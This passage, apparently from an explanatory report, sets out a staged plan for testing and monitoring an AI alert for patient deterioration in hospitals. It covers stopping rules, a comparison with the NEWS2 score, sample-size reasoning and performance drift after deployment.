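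| Silent trial | 4,500 admissions at one hospital; 3 months | It loses that advantage on new patients, or raises more alerts than the response team can answer |
| Simulator study | 40 nurses and doctors, 20 cases each with the AI and 20 without; during the silent trial | Staff with the AI catch 20 percentage points fewer of the patients it misses |
| Early live use | 500 patients on four wards; 10 weeks | Reviewers trace a serious injury or death to the tool, or nurses skip routine checks on patients without alerts |
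| Staggered roll-out | Four hospitals in random order, 72,000 admissions; 12 months | Deaths and cardiac arrests rise beyond a limit that an independent committee set beforehand |
| Routine use | Every alert logged, with 50 alerts and 50 patients without alerts reviewed each month; permanent | Accuracy falls below the limit from the silent trial, or the data the AI needs stop arriving |

How an AI alert compares with the current score depends on the threshold used. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a hospital's test of an AI alert on 2,625 patients, 86 of whom deteriorated. The AI's amber alert caught 20% of these events, and 45% of its alerts were right. NEWS2, the current score, which is based on vital signs, caught 38% at its usual high-risk threshold, but only 16% of its alerts were right. Which looks better therefore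 depends on whether missed patients or false alarms matter more. With a stricter threshold, NEWS2 caught 18%, about as many as the AI, but only 23% of its alerts were right, so the AI was clearly better at a similar detection rate.

If about 3% of patients deteriorate, as in that study, the silent trial would include roughly 150 cases, enough to measure the share the AI catches to within about eight percentage points. If the AI flags 8% of patients, staff would receive four new alerts a day, and the hospital could check whether the response team has time for them.

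In the simulator, each person would see 20 cases with the AI, including two patients whose deterioration it misses and two false alarms. The cases without the AI would include similar patients. That gives 80 decisions about patients the AI misses and 80 about similar patients without the AI, just enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share that staff catch. The test could easily miss a smaller effect, so passing it would not prove that staff stay equally vigilant with the alert.

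With 500 patients, early live use would include only about 15 deteriorations, too few to show whether lives were saved. Researchers should instead look at what staff do. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) suggests judging sepsis alerts by whether they lead to earlier recognition and treatment without too many alerts or unnecessary treatment. Similar measures would work here. A single serious event should pause the roll-out while reviewers investigate, because with so few patients nobody can tell whether it was bad luck.

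The staggered roll-out should count deaths and cardiac arrests, not transfers to intensive care. Transfers could rise because patients are getting worse or because the alert is working and staff are moving them earlier. If the effect is small, even 72,000 admissions may not be enough to show whether the tool saves lives. If the result is unclear, the hospitals could keep the tool to save time or reduce false alarms, as long as they do not cut staff because of it or describe it as proven to save lives.

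The whole sequence takes about 20 months, plus time for approvals and analysis, but the first wards would be using the alert after about five months. The hospitals would not have to choose between adopting the alert immediately and waiting two years.

Hospitals need to keep checking AI systems after they start using them. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems after their introduction. One system scored 0.82 for ranking patients by risk before use, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 later, and its risk estimates also became less accurate. A hospital that looked only at the first six months would have seen little wrong with the ranking. If the vendor changes the model or the display, the hospital should repeat the silent trial or the simulator study, whichever the change could affect.
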